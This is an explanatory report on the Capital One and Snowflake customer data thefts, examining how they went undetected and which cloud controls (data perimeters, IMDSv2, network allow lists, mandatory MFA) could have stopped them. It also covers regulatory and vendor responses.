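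A rule that requires all three signs also misses more thieves. The group often used Snowflake's own programs, which many customers' employees also use, and a login through the computer in Washington State would not have looked foreign to an American customer.

A company could also look for other signs, such as the long runs of permission checks that came before several of the thefts. An analyst who has worked with the same tables for years has little reason to run hundreds of these checks. An alert on them could arrive before the export if the company used the version of the query history that has no delay.

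Customers could also have looked for vulnerable accounts before any theft. Snowflake's documentation includes a sample query that lists each login with its IP address, the program used and both authentication factors. By checking the results for logins with no second factor, customers could have identified the accounts that a thief could open with only a stolen password.

### Someone has to answer

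If checking an alert takes 15 minutes, 20 alerts a day take five hours, or most of one person's working day. After a few weeks of only harmless alerts, that person might well check the next one less carefully or switch the rule off.

Lists of suspicious internet addresses can flag the wrong person because providers reassign addresses. One that a thief used in April may belong to an ordinary customer in June. Datadog Security Labs, the research team of a company that sells monitoring software, warns of this problem and recommends treating a match as a reason to look at what else the address did.

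An alert about a person can be simple to check. If an analyst's account logs in from Romania, someone can call her and ask whether she is there. An alert about a machine's role is harder to check, because whoever responds needs to know what the machine is supposed to do, and the engineer who set it up may have left years ago. But a firewall doesn't travel as an analyst might, so an unusual request from its role deserves more suspicion.

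Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* (2025) recommended that companies look for departures from normal activity and act on them promptly. The advice is sensible, but it omits the hard part, which is deciding how many false alarms a company has the capacity to check. Companies can avoid some of this checking with controls that automatically block suspicious requests.

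### What the bank's regulator found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued two orders against Capital One in August 2020. One required the bank to change its practices, and the other imposed an $80 million penalty.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) describes failures at Capital One starting around 2015, about four years before the theft. The OCC found that the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before moving its technology to the cloud. It also found that the bank lacked suitable network security controls and adequate data loss prevention (tools that detect or block sensitive data on its way out).

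The OCC also found that the bank lacked "effective dispositioning of alerts". To disposition an alert is to decide what it means and act on it or close it. This suggests that the bank's systems did produce alerts in the cloud, but its staff did not always handle them properly. The OCC didn't say in its order whether any of those alerts concerned Thompson, so it is unclear whether her activity raised an alert that someone dismissed or no alert.

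Internal audit, the department that checks a company's own controls, had missed many weaknesses in the cloud systems and had not effectively reported those it did find to the board's audit committee. The OCC found that the board had not held managers accountable for some of the concerns the auditors had raised.

Capital One neither admitted nor denied the findings, which is common in a settlement. The findings don't mention the theft, so they show poor practices but don't establish which ones let Thompson go unnoticed. The OCC did order the bank's auditors to learn from an analysis of the breach.

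The OCC required the bank to:

- submit a risk assessment to the regulator before any major technology change
- develop ways to detect and prevent the unauthorised release of sensitive data outside its systems
- make a list of its cloud controls, test them and keep track of any gaps
- set up a committee of at least three members, most of them directors from outside the bank's staff, to oversee the work.

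The OCC (2020) said it penalized the bank for the missing risk assessment and for being slow to correct its deficiencies, but gave it credit for notifying customers. Cleary Gottlieb's *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020) describes this as the first significant penalty against a bank over a data breach or the OCC's information security guidelines. The penalty came to about 75 cents for each person affected. The OCC ended the order in 2022 because it thought the bank had made enough progress, according to the banking writer Ken Chase.

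### How often do outsiders notice first?

Organisations often learn of a theft from someone else, as Capital One and the Snowflake customers did. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the intrusions the company investigated in 2025. The attacker told them in 14% of cases, and another outsider did in 34%.

In 2024, organisations discovered the breach themselves in only 43% of cases. Capital One, AT&T, Advance Auto Parts and Neiman Marcus, four of the six companies compared in the previous section, clearly or probably learned of the theft from someone else. If each had a 43% chance of finding the theft first, the chance that none of them would is about one in ten.

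Hearing about a theft from an outsider first is weak evidence that these companies monitored their systems worse than others. Three of the four were Snowflake customers hit in the same campaign. Mandiant and Snowflake were warning customers during it, so an outsider was more likely than usual to tell them first. The attackers also had reason to contact their victims because they wanted ransoms. In the 2025 ransomware cases, attackers announced the intrusion 44% of the time.

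Mandiant also measures dwell time, the number of days from the start of an intrusion to its discovery. The median was 14 days in 2025 and 11 in 2024. Among the five Snowflake customers with known dates, the median was 39 days, although AT&T learned of the theft after only five. Capital One took 117 days to discover its theft, but that was in 2019, when intruders typically went unnoticed for longer.

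A shorter dwell time doesn't necessarily mean better monitoring. If an attacker sends a ransom note after three days, the dwell time is three days even if the victim had noticed nothing before then. A rise in median dwell time can also reflect a different mix of attackers.

These percentages come from investigations by one firm, Mandiant, which according to Google Cloud took over 500,000 hours in 2025. A company that stops an intruder within an hour may never hire Mandiant, so the sample probably leaves out many intrusions that were caught quickly. Small businesses that can't afford an investigation are probably missing too.

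Any such sample leaves out undiscovered thefts, and their number is unknown. Google Cloud describes espionage groups and insiders who try to stay hidden for as long as possible, while criminals like the Snowflake group have to reveal themselves to collect a ransom. The true median dwell time could therefore be much longer than 14 days, especially for thieves who want to use the data rather than sell it.

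## Which controls could have kept the data in?

A cloud platform can refuse a request with valid credentials if it comes from an unapproved network. Thompson reached Capital One's storage through Tor and a VPN service, and the group that stole from Snowflake's customers logged in through commercial VPNs. The bank's firewall had no need to read files through Tor. Rules restricting access to approved networks could have stopped most of the copying in both cases, and customers could already write such rules at the time.

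### Three tests on every request

A data perimeter is a set of rules that allow access to data only when the identity, the network and the destination are all trusted. AWS advises its customers to deny any request that fails one of these tests. AWS was already teaching the idea in May 2022, when *Building a data perimeter in AWS* (Yatskevich, 2022) presented the perimeter as a coarse check on top of each role's detailed permissions.

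Customers write each test as a condition in a policy. AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* lists the available conditions, and the table gives one or two for each test.

| Test | Condition | What it compares | Example of a request it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted identity | `aws:PrincipalOrgID` | The organisation that the caller's role belongs to | A stranger uses his own AWS account to read a bucket that an engineer opened to everyone by mistake |
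| Trusted network | `aws:SourceIp` or `aws:SourceVpce` | The address or private connection the request came through | A thief uses a server's credentials from home |
| Trusted destination | `aws:ResourceOrgID` | The organisation that owns the bucket | An employee copies the bank's files into a personal bucket |

Thompson's requests would have passed two of these tests, and only the network test could have blocked them. The identity was trusted because the role belonged to Capital One, and the destination was trusted because the buckets did too. The data ended up on her own server in Seattle, but the destination test wouldn't have covered that server, because it wasn't an AWS resource and the test checks only the resource that a request names.

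The destination test matters more when the thief is already inside the company's network. AWS recommends applying it to the company's roles and to its network. If the thief uses credentials from his own AWS account, a rule on the company's roles doesn't affect him, but a rule on its network still does.

### How a customer of Amazon writes a network rule

Companies usually run their AWS servers in a virtual private cloud (VPC), a private network inside Amazon's cloud. A private endpoint connects that network to S3 without using the public internet. Each endpoint has an identifier, which a policy can check. A bank could attach this rule to a bucket of card applications:

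```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::card-applications/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": { "aws:SourceVpce": "vpce-1a2b3c4d" }
  }
}
```

The rule denies everyone (`"*"`) permission to read files in the bucket unless the request comes through the bank's own endpoint. In AWS, a denial overrides any permission granted elsewhere. So even if a firewall's role can read every bucket, a thief who uses the role's credentials from outside the bank's network can't read the files.

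The bank can also attach a network condition to a role, so that a server's role works only from the server's own VPC and stolen credentials are useless elsewhere. Datadog describes this as a common use of data perimeters. Two other types of policy cover a whole organisation. A service control policy limits what the organisation's own identities can do, and a resource control policy limits access to its resources by any identity, inside or outside the organisation.

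| Control | What it covers | Available since |
|---|---|---|
| Private endpoint for S3 | One private network | 2015 |
| Bucket policy tied to an endpoint | One bucket | 2015 |
| Network condition on a server's role | One role | 2015, for requests through an endpoint |
| Service control policy | All the organisation's identities | 2017, but with conditions only since late March 2019 |
| Resource control policy | All the organisation's resources of the supported types | November 2024 |
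| Conditions that recognise all of an organisation's endpoints | Every endpoint, including new ones | August 2025 |

The conditions added in August 2025 make policies easier to maintain. Before then, a company that opened a new endpoint had to add it to each policy that listed endpoints individually.

### Would these rules have stopped Thompson?

The table's judgements assume that Thompson would have used the same three commands and that the bank had set each control correctly. "Blocked" means that the control would have stopped the step as she carried it out, though she might still have found another way.

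| Step | Control | Did it exist in March 2019? | Probable effect | How it could have failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the credentials through the firewall | IMDSv2 | No | Blocked | A flaw that let her run programs on the server | Wiz's assessment |
| List the buckets through Tor | Network condition on the firewall's role | Yes | Blocked | She relays the requests through the firewall | Martini on the Tor connections; Datadog on the rule |
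| Copy the files | Bucket policies tied to an endpoint | Yes | Blocked for each bucket with the policy | The bank misses some of its 700 buckets | AWS on the condition |
| Copy the files | Narrower permissions for the role | Yes | Blocked | The thief finds a role that needs the files | Martini on the role's normal work |
| Copy the files | Service control policy with a network condition | Only just | Blocked | An exception covers the firewall | AWS on the policy |
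| Copy the files | Resource control policy with a network condition | No | Blocked | An exception covers the bucket | AWS on the policy |
| Copy the files | Trusted destinations only | In part | None | The buckets were the bank's own | AWS on the test |
| List and copy | Logging | Yes | Recorded | Nobody reads the log | The bank's own logs |

The network condition on the firewall's role looks like the best of these. The firewall ran on a server that never left the bank's network, so the condition would have disrupted little daily work. The bank could also have applied it without knowing which of its 700 buckets held sensitive data.

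Thompson might have got around a rule limiting S3 access to the bank's network by sending her storage requests through the firewall, as she had done to get the credentials. The requests would then have reached S3 from inside the bank's network. Whether this would have worked depends on which requests the firewall relayed and how the server connected to S3, and the complaint describes neither. But about 30 gigabytes would have had to leave through one of the bank's own servers, where its network sensors might have detected the transfer.

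A thief can also set up a server inside the victim's cloud account, as Thompson did in other victims' accounts to mine cryptocurrency. If a company puts the network condition only on its buckets, a thief whose credentials allow creating servers might create one in an allowed network and read the files from there. Putting a condition on the role as well could stop the thief from creating the server.

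### Snowflake's allow lists

By default, a user can connect to Snowflake from any computer, according to Snowflake's *Controlling network traffic with network policies*. A customer can change this with a network policy, Snowflake's version of an allow list. Once the customer lists one address, Snowflake blocks every other address of that type.

An allow list covering the whole account would probably have stopped the 2024 thefts at login. If a company had approved only its own offices, the list would have excluded the group's VPN addresses and the computer it allegedly used in Washington State.

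Customers can also connect their own network to Snowflake privately and write a rule that names the private connection. On its own, this rule has no effect on requests from the public internet. To keep those out, the customer needs a second rule that blocks all public addresses. A company that wrote only the first rule might think it had blocked public access when someone could still log in from the internet with a stolen password.

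A stage, or file area, needs separate protection because its files are in the cloud provider's storage, where a user's program can download them directly. Snowflake's *Network rules* explains that a rule based on IP addresses covers only the Snowflake service by default. On AWS, the customer has to turn on another setting to extend the rule to internal stages, which Snowflake hosts.

Suppose an employee logs in from the office and creates a link to a file in a stage. Unless the customer has turned on the extra setting, someone at home could use the link even though the allow list would refuse a login from there. In 2024 Snowflake changed how it creates these links so that network rules could apply to them, according to Snowflake's *Network policies*.

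The stage settings were fairly new when the thefts began. Snowflake's *August 16-17, 2023 — 7.28 Release Notes* (2023) announced a way to block public access to stages on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A month later, Snowflake's *September 18-19, 2023 — 7.33 Release Notes* (2023) announced network rules for stages on AWS, but only as a preview. The gap would have mattered less in this campaign than it seems, because the group had to log in before it could create a stage.

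### Which export limits cover an internal stage?

Three of Snowflake's settings also restrict where users can send data outside Snowflake. One stops users from exporting a table directly to a web address written in the command. The other two require users to use a storage integration, a connection to outside storage that hides the credentials from them. Snowflake recommended all three in a blog post on preventing data theft.

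Turning on all three settings would not have stopped UNC5537 or reduced the amount of data it stole, because its temporary stages were inside Snowflake.

A fourth setting, `PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES`, does cover this route by stopping users from exporting tables to internal stages, but it is off by default. According to Snowflake's *Changes to the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL and PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INTERNAL_STAGES parameters*, any user could set it for their own login until a change in early 2025. If customers already had the setting in 2024, a thief with a stolen login could therefore have switched it off. Only an administrator with the ACCOUNTADMIN role can do so now.

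Even with the setting on, a thief can run a select query and save the results. The group used select queries for some tables anyway. This is hardly slower than unloading to a stage for a table of 60,000 customers, but it would have been much slower for 50 billion call records.

### Hiding rows and columns

Two other kinds of policy limit what a user sees in a table. A masking policy hides the values in a column from some roles, for instance by showing only the last four digits of a phone number. A row access policy leaves out whole rows, so that a store manager sees only her own store's sales. Customers could use both by the time Snowflake's *February 2023* (2023) announced a feature for tracking them.

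These policies still help after a thief has logged in, because the thief can export only the data that the stolen login gives access to. An analyst who studies which phone masts are overloaded needs the time and place of each call, but not the full phone numbers. If AT&T had masked the numbers for that role, a thief with the analyst's login would have had far more trouble working out who had called whom. But some employees, such as fraud investigators tracing calls between suspects, need the real values, and a thief with one of their logins could still export everything they have access to.

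The next table judges the Snowflake controls in the same way, and its entries are counterfactual too.

| Step | Control | Did it exist in April 2024? | Probable effect | How it could have failed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in with a stolen password | MFA | Yes, but optional | Blocked | The thief has a session cookie instead | TechTarget, quoting Mandiant |
| Log in from a VPN | Allow list for the whole account | Yes | Blocked | One user has a looser list | TechTarget on the missing lists; Snowflake on how they work |
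| Log in from a VPN | Private connection and a block on public addresses | Yes, though some features were in preview | Blocked | The customer forgets the block | Snowflake |
| Read the tables | Row and column policies | Yes | Blocked for hidden data only | The stolen login can see the real values | Snowflake |
| Copy tables into a temporary stage | Ban on exports to internal stages | Probably | Slowed | The thief turns it off or uses select queries | Snowflake |
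| Copy tables into a temporary stage | Limits on outside storage | Yes | None | The stage was inside Snowflake | CyberMaterial on the stage |
| Download the files | Network rules for stages on AWS | In preview | Blocked | The extra setting is off | Snowflake |
| Download the files | Block on public access to stages on Azure | Yes | Blocked | The customer never turns it on | Snowflake |
| All steps | Query history | Yes | Recorded | Nobody reads it in time | Mandiant's guide |

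The allow list was the obvious choice among these controls, and the advice to use one was public. On 4 April 2024, ten days before the first login in Mandiant's timeline, the consultancy phData (2024) advised Snowflake customers to apply a strict network policy to all users and to use MFA.

### Why not cap how much anyone can read?

A quota could limit the damage even if a thief passes every other check. Snowflake has similar settings, but they don't amount to a quota. Its parameter documentation describes a limit on the number of rows in a result, which applies only to programs that use one particular interface and is off by default. Each command also has a time limit, which is two days by default.

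A shorter time limit on queries would slow a thief down, although he could copy the table in pieces, one month of data at a time. He might also raise the limit, because users can change it for their own sessions. An administrator can prevent that by also setting the limit on the computing cluster that runs the queries, since Snowflake enforces the lower of the two.

A quota should also cap the rows that leave the warehouse rather than the rows a query reads. If an analyst asks for total milk sales in March, the database may read 200 million rows to produce one number. A cap on rows read would block her query even though almost no data leaves. The quota also has to include files that users download from stages.

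Suppose each login may take out 100 million rows a day, and each stolen record fills one row. The quota's effect would depend heavily on the size of the table:

| Data | Rows | Time to copy with one login |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T's call and text records | 50 billion | 500 days |
| Ticketmaster's users, by the highest press figure | 560 million | 6 days |
| Neiman Marcus customers | About 60,000 | Part of one day |
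| Santander's American employees | 12,786 | Part of one day |

The daily quota per login would have made the AT&T theft impractical with a single login, but a thief with ten logins could copy ten times as much per day. A thief would still have taken all of Santander's staff records on the first day, and a Social Security number is arguably worse to lose than a call record.

Legitimate users would run into the quota too. A nightly backup exports whole tables, and a data scientist forecasting sales may need several years of receipts at once. If the company exempts the backup program, that program's login becomes the best one to steal. If it instead raises the quota enough for every legitimate user, a thief will be able to export most customer tables without exceeding it.

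Companies buy a data warehouse partly to move large tables in and out of it, so any tight cap on transfers is unpopular. A customer also could not safely base a quota on the log's network figures, which Mandiant found unreliable. Caps may suit AI model weights better, because the weights are a few very large files that seldom need to leave.

### What network rules break

A rule that blocks thieves will also block some legitimate users and programs. The most common complaint is about integrations, the connections between the warehouse and other companies' software. Export limits are milder, but they can also disrupt legitimate work. The security company Tenable's check *4.8 Ensure that the PREVENT_UNLOAD_TO_INLINE_URL account parameter is set to true* warns that the setting can break existing manual and automated exports. It advises customers to find these exports and move them to a permitted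 route before turning the setting on.

Allow lists have a similar problem, because the addresses of cloud services keep changing. *Automating Snowflake Network Policies for Azure Services* (2025) notes that Azure publishes a new list of its services' addresses every week. A company that copies the list by hand will eventually lock out its own dashboards. The article proposes a program that downloads the list and updates Snowflake's rules.

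Automation keeps the list current but can leave it too broad, because some published address ranges belong to services that many companies share. A customer that approves every Azure address also approves servers that anyone can rent, and the Snowflake group routinely rented servers. A private connection avoids this problem because it belongs to one customer.

Before enforcing a rule on AWS, a company can test it against past traffic with an AWS tool that uses CloudTrail logs. The test covers only logged activity, so a company that never turned on the logging of file reads would learn little about who reads its files.

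Exceptions are harder to deal with because most of them are reasonable. AWS tells customers to allow for its own services and trusted partners when they define their expected networks. In Snowflake, a network policy for one user overrides the policy for the whole account. An administrator can therefore let a travelling salesman log in from any address, and the company's strict list then no longer protects his login.

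Snowflake recommends many small rules with a comment explaining each, which at least makes old exceptions easier to find. It also limits the lists that protect stages to 10 address ranges per rule in the cheaper editions and about 250 per policy in the more expensive ones. A company with 30 branch offices could easily reach the lower limit.

Contractors often work from home, on connections whose addresses change. Some of the stolen passwords came from their laptops, so exempting them from the address rules would give up much of the benefit. The company can instead have them connect through its own VPN or use a virtual desktop that runs inside its network. Either option costs money and annoys the contractors, but the company then needs to approve only its own addresses.

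A thief who controls an approved laptop is still dangerous, because his requests come from a trusted address. The Snowflake group probably couldn't have attacked this way in most cases. It relied on old passwords from infostealer logs, and nothing suggests that it still controlled the infected machines.

Attacks on trusted suppliers are a more serious limit on controls that rely on approved network addresses. Google Cloud reports that criminals steal tokens from outside software services and use them to quietly take large amounts of data. A thief who controls the supplier's systems can send requests from an address the customer has approved. The customer can limit the loss by giving the supplier access to only a few tables. A Snowflake customer can also write a network policy for that one integration, but the policy does not restrict access to internal stages.

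### How many companies use data perimeters?

Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined thousands of its customers' cloud accounts and found that 55% of the companies in the sample had some kind of data perimeter on AWS, up from 40% a year earlier.

| Where the customer put the rule | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the places below | 40% | 55% |
| Bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private endpoints | 13% | 19% |
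| Service control policies | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resource control policies | 0.1% | 0.4% |

The 55% figure overstates how many companies would have stopped a theft like Thompson's. Datadog counted a company if any of its policies contained any one of about 15 conditions. A company that restricts a single bucket of website pictures would count, even if a thief could read its customer records from anywhere. Many of the conditions test the identity or the destination, and Thompson's requests would have passed both tests.

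Organisation-wide policies remain rare, although they would protect a new bucket from its first day and 96% of the companies already use AWS Organizations, the service for setting them. Many administrators probably prefer to start with bucket policies because a mistake in one breaks access only to that bucket, while an organisation-wide mistake can lock out every application the company runs.

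## What did Amazon and Snowflake change in their defaults?

Customers have to set up a data perimeter themselves, and they also had to set up most of the other controls that could have stopped the two thefts. But the provider decides which controls are on by default. Amazon and Snowflake both said that nobody had broken into their platforms to reach the customers' data, and the evidence supports them. Their critics objected to the default settings, which both companies have since changed, Amazon starting in November 2019 and Snowflake in July 2024.

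### The dispute over responsibility

Senator Ron Wyden wrote to Amazon in August 2019, soon after Thompson's arrest. He argued that a configuration error at one company draws attention to that company, but similar errors at several should prompt people to ask whether the technology needs to be safer and whether its maker shares the blame. Finextra's *US lawmakers intensify questioning over Capital One data breach* (2019) quotes the letter.

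Stephen Schmidt, the security chief of AWS, replied that he knew of no other "noteworthy" compromises of its customers, though he might not have heard of a small number, according to Banking Dive. He also promised that Amazon would start scanning public internet addresses for misconfigurations, much as Thompson had done. The trial later strengthened Wyden's argument. Thompson had obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations with a script that looked for one kind of firewall mistake, so many of them had probably made that mistake.

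In October, Wyden and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, to investigate Amazon. In the letter, released by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, they accused Amazon of selling "defective cloud computing services". They had two main arguments, both about server-side request forgery (SSRF), the trick that Thompson very probably used:

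- **Competitors had already acted.** CRN reports the senators' claim that Google had included mandatory protection against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017.
- **Amazon knew.** A researcher had given a high-profile demonstration of the problem in 2014. The senators also released an email of August 2018 that appeared to warn Amazon about it, with a reply in which the company promised to look into the issue, according to BloombergQuint's *Senators Ask FTC to Probe Amazon Actions in Capital One Breach*. Thompson copied the bank's files about seven months after that email.

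An AWS spokesperson called the letter "baseless and a publicity attempt from opportunistic politicians". Amazon argued that the bank had misconfigured its own firewall, that Thompson could have used other methods instead of SSRF once she was in, and that AWS gave customers clear guidance on SSRF. Schmidt added that Amazon sold its own firewall that could block such attacks.

The argument about other methods is weak, because the FBI's complaint mentions no earlier break-in. The point about guidance is fair, but the senators' comparison with Google and Microsoft still holds, because those companies' customers had the protection whether or not they read any guidance. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter and declined to comment further.

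Snowflake made a similar defence five years later. Snowflake (2024) wrote on its security page on 30 May that it had no evidence of any vulnerability, misconfiguration or breach of its product. It repeated this on 2 June in a joint statement with Mandiant and CrowdStrike, another security firm, and said on 9 July that both firms had completed their investigations and confirmed it.

A week later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley sent Snowflake five questions. In their letter, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2024), they blamed the customers for old passwords and missing MFA, which they said seemed to be gross negligence. But they also asked why Snowflake had not enforced MFA or noticed the thefts in time to stop them.

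Snowflake disclosed that the thieves had also entered a former employee's demo account, which the company said held no sensitive data. They got in because the account was not behind MFA or Okta, a login service, "unlike Snowflake's corporate and production systems". Snowflake therefore already considered a password alone too weak for its own important systems, but it let customers who kept call records and payrolls on the platform choose whether to require more than a password.

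### How IMDSv2 stops a forged request

The metadata service, from which a cloud server fetches its role's temporary credentials, used to answer any plain request that reached it. The second version, IMDSv2, requires software to ask twice. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* describes the exchange:

1. A program on the server sends a PUT request to the service. Browsers mostly send GET requests, which ask for a page, while PUT requests normally upload something.
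2. The service replies with a secret session token. The token lasts up to six hours and works only from the server that asked for it.
3. The program sends a second request, this time for the credentials, and includes the token in a header, one of the labelled lines that accompany a web request.

Ordinary software handles all this automatically. A forged request usually fails at the first step, which requires a PUT request. A firewall that wrongly relays requests to the metadata service will seldom relay a PUT, and AWS says it checked this by studying other companies' firewall products and the ways customers misconfigure them. Many SSRF flaws also let the attacker choose only the address of a request, which isn't enough to turn a GET into a PUT.

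Some flaws let the attacker set headers as well. A service that only checked for a fixed, publicly known header would give such an attacker credentials. IMDSv2 checks for a secret token that is different in every session, so the attacker would have to make the server send the PUT request, get the token from the reply, and then make the server send a second request containing it.

Two further checks deal with servers that relay traffic for others. Software that relays web requests usually adds a header called X-Forwarded-For, which records the original caller's address, and IMDSv2 does not issue a token to any request that has one. The other check uses a counter in every internet packet. Each machine that forwards the packet subtracts one from the counter and discards the packet if the counter reaches zero. The counter typically starts at 64, but it starts at 1 in the packet containing the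 token. A program on the server can therefore receive the packet, but a server that tries to forward it to an outsider discards it.

Two parts of AWS's new design would probably each have stopped Thompson's attack. The bank's firewall would have had to relay a PUT request, which few firewalls do. It may also have added an X-Forwarded-For header, which would have caused the request to be rejected. Krebs on Security's source said the firewall ran with the Apache web server, and AWS names Apache among the programs that normally add this header. AWS claims only that the design stops "the vast majority" of such attacks.

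### Amazon left the old version on

Amazon released IMDSv2 in mid-November 2019, according to Check Point's *AWS Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) Best Practices* (2020). That was less than four months after Thompson's arrest and the month after the senators' letter. The study of firewall products must have taken some time, so Amazon had probably started work before the letter arrived.

AWS called the old version "fully secure" in its launch post and left both versions on by default. A server with both on has almost none of the new protection, because an attacker can send the old kind of request. Amazon's updated software tools began using IMDSv2 automatically, so a company that installed them could easily think it had switched, even though its servers still answered old requests from anyone who could get one relayed.

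To be safe, a customer had to turn off the old version, but first had to check whether any of its programs still needed it. Amazon provided a counter that tracks each server's requests to the old version. Once the counter stays at zero, an administrator can turn the old version off without breaking anything.

A customer could also protect its data before finishing that work. Amazon began to mark each set of credentials with the version that had issued it, and a bucket's policy can check the mark. For example, a bank with an ageing program that works only with the old version can leave that version on for the program's server, and set the bucket of card applications to reject any credentials issued through it. Someone who tricks the server into giving up its credentials can still use them elsewhere, but not to read the applications.

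Datadog Security Labs called customers "unfortunately slow to adopt the updated service". Their delay is understandable, because somebody has to check every old script, and a successful update makes no noticeable difference.

Amazon took the next step in November 2023, four years after releasing IMDSv2. InfoQ (2023) reported that new types of server would support only IMDSv2, although customers could still turn the old version on during the transition. A company that kept renting the types it already used still had to make the change itself. Those servers are also the most likely to run software that somebody set up years ago and forgot.

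### Snowflake's steps towards mandatory MFA

Until July 2024, Snowflake apparently had no setting that let an administrator require MFA for every user in a customer's account. Snowflake announced one on 9 July, describing it as new and saying it had been working on ways to let administrators make MFA mandatory. Customers could already require a second factor by sending their employees through a separate login service that demanded one. But a customer that relied on Snowflake's own passwords seems to have depended on each user to turn MFA on, which weakens the argument that the missing MFA was purely the customers' fault.

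Snowflake made its later changes in stages. The table combines its announcements with the schedule in its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins*. The last column lists the logins that an attacker could still get through with only a stolen password.

| Date | Change | What a stolen password alone could still open |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2024 | Administrators can require MFA for all users | Any account whose administrator has not done so |
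| October 2024 | MFA by default for human users in new accounts | Older accounts, and service users with passwords |
| September 2025–January 2026 | MFA for all human users who log in to Snowsight, the web interface, with a password | Logins through other programs, and older service users |
| May–July 2026 | MFA in every program for new human users; no new service users with passwords | Existing users, outside Snowsight |
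| August–October 2026 | MFA for all human users with passwords; no passwords for service users | Reader and trial accounts |

The October 2024 default could not have protected any of that year's victims because it applied only to new accounts, which start out empty. Existing accounts with years of customer records were not covered until the later stages.

The stage that began in September 2025 also left a large gap. According to Snowflake's documentation, existing users could still log in with only a password through anything but Snowsight, even if they had enrolled in MFA. Customers could choose stricter rules. Two of the programs used in the 2024 thefts, SnowSQL and DBeaver, don't connect through Snowsight, so a thief with a stolen password could still have used DBeaver to enter many accounts in the spring of 2026.

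In September 2024, Snowflake announced that new passwords would need at least 14 characters instead of 8, and that users could not reuse any of their last five. Longer passwords are harder to guess, but an infostealer can copy them just as easily.

A leaked-password check is better suited to the 2024 thefts. It typically compares users' passwords with collections that criminals trade, and blocks any matches. Snowflake listed one, Leaked Password Protection, among its recent features in December 2024. About four in five of the logins used in the campaign had leaked beforehand, so a check with access to all those leaks could have stopped most of them. Without that access, it would have missed passwords sold only privately.

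A nightly backup program can't type a code from a phone, so Snowflake has separate login rules for programs. The administrator labels each user as a person or a service, and a user without a label counts as a person. Service users cannot have passwords, so they log in with a cryptographic key or a token from another login system.

Older programs that could log in only with a password got a temporary label, LEGACY_SERVICE, which exempted them from the second factor. An administrator could presumably have given a person the same label so that person could skip the second factor. The stage scheduled for May to July 2026 stops administrators from giving the label to more users, and the last stage removes it.

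Snowflake presented both the new default and the end of password-only logins as part of the Secure by Design pledge, a voluntary commitment it signed in 2024. In the pledge, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber defence agency, asks software makers to build protection into their products so that customers don't have to add it. The pledge may have helped, but Snowflake's own updates suggest that the thefts prompted the changes. On 7 June 2024, in an update on the investigation, the company said it was developing a plan to require controls such as MFA or network policies.

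### The deadline moved by almost a year

In December 2024, Snowflake promised to block all password-only logins by November 2025. It planned to require MFA for every password login by human users by August 2025. In May 2025, Snowflake (2025) exempted logins outside the web interface until March 2026. It then moved the final deadline to August 2026, and in October 2025 extended it to October 2026. It said customers had found the earlier milestones too complex.

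Snowflake's *Feb 12, 2026* (2026) announced a tool that finds users who don't yet meet the rules, explains how to bring each one into compliance and lets customers extend their deadlines.

Snowflake is applying the last stage one account at a time. On 6 August, its documentation still gave a schedule of August to October, according to The Hacker News' *Snowflake Hacker Pleads Guilty Over Breaches Affecting at Least 100 Million People* (2026). Keboola, which runs Snowflake accounts for its own customers, gave 7 September as the start date for those accounts in its notice *Action Required* and warned that other accounts might start earlier or later. The scheduled period had not ended by early October, so some accounts may still accept a password alone, two and a half years after the first known thefts.

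The exemptions will remain after October. A trial account seldom contains anything valuable. Reader accounts matter more, because companies use them to share data with outsiders who are not Snowflake customers. A thief with a reader's password would see only what the company had chosen to share, but that could still include personal records.

### What MFA doesn't cover

MFA protects the login. The browser then receives a session token, and a thief who copies it can take over the session until it expires, without the password or the phone.

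Programs can't confirm a login on a phone. The keys that replace service users' passwords are harder to guess, and people don't reuse them on other websites, but a thief who copies a key file can log in with it. Snowflake also introduced access tokens as a "drop-in replacement for passwords" in analysis programs that don't yet support MFA, though each token is also a single secret. Snowflake strongly advises customers to combine keys with a network policy, so that a stolen key won't work from an unknown address.

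Connected applications have the same weakness, and one application may hold tokens for hundreds of companies. Suppose a retailer wants a dashboard service to warn it when sales drop. An administrator logs in once with MFA and approves the connection. The service receives a token, often through a standard called OAuth, and uses it every few minutes to read the sales tables without anyone entering a second factor again. If thieves break into the dashboard service, they can take all its customers' tokens, and the customers' own MFA won't stop them.

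### Thefts through connected applications in 2025 and 2026

Thieves used this route on a large scale in August 2025. The sales software company Salesloft announced a security problem in Drift, its AI chat application, which many businesses had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. Thieves had taken Drift's OAuth credentials and used them to copy data from Salesforce customers. IT Brew's *Forgot about Salesforce data theft?* (2026) names HackerOne, Workday, Dynatrace and Qualys among the companies affected.

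The thieves also searched the copied data for more keys. Salesforce cut off the stolen Drift tokens, but it could not cancel keys to other services that employees had pasted into customer records. Those keys, like the old passwords in the Snowflake campaign, work until each company replaces them. In January 2026, five months after the theft, the food delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and said it faced extortion demands. IT Brew, citing the news site BleepingComputer, traces these to data from the Drift thefts.

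Snowflake customers lost data in the same way in April 2026. Anodot, whose software monitors business data for sudden changes, held tokens for its customers' databases. The extortion group ShinyHunters broke into Anodot and used the tokens to copy data from more than a dozen Snowflake customers, according to TechRadar's *Third-party integration tool Anodot data breach hits Snowflake customers*. That is more than the ten victims in the first indictment over the 2024 thefts, but far fewer than the 165 organisations that received warnings.

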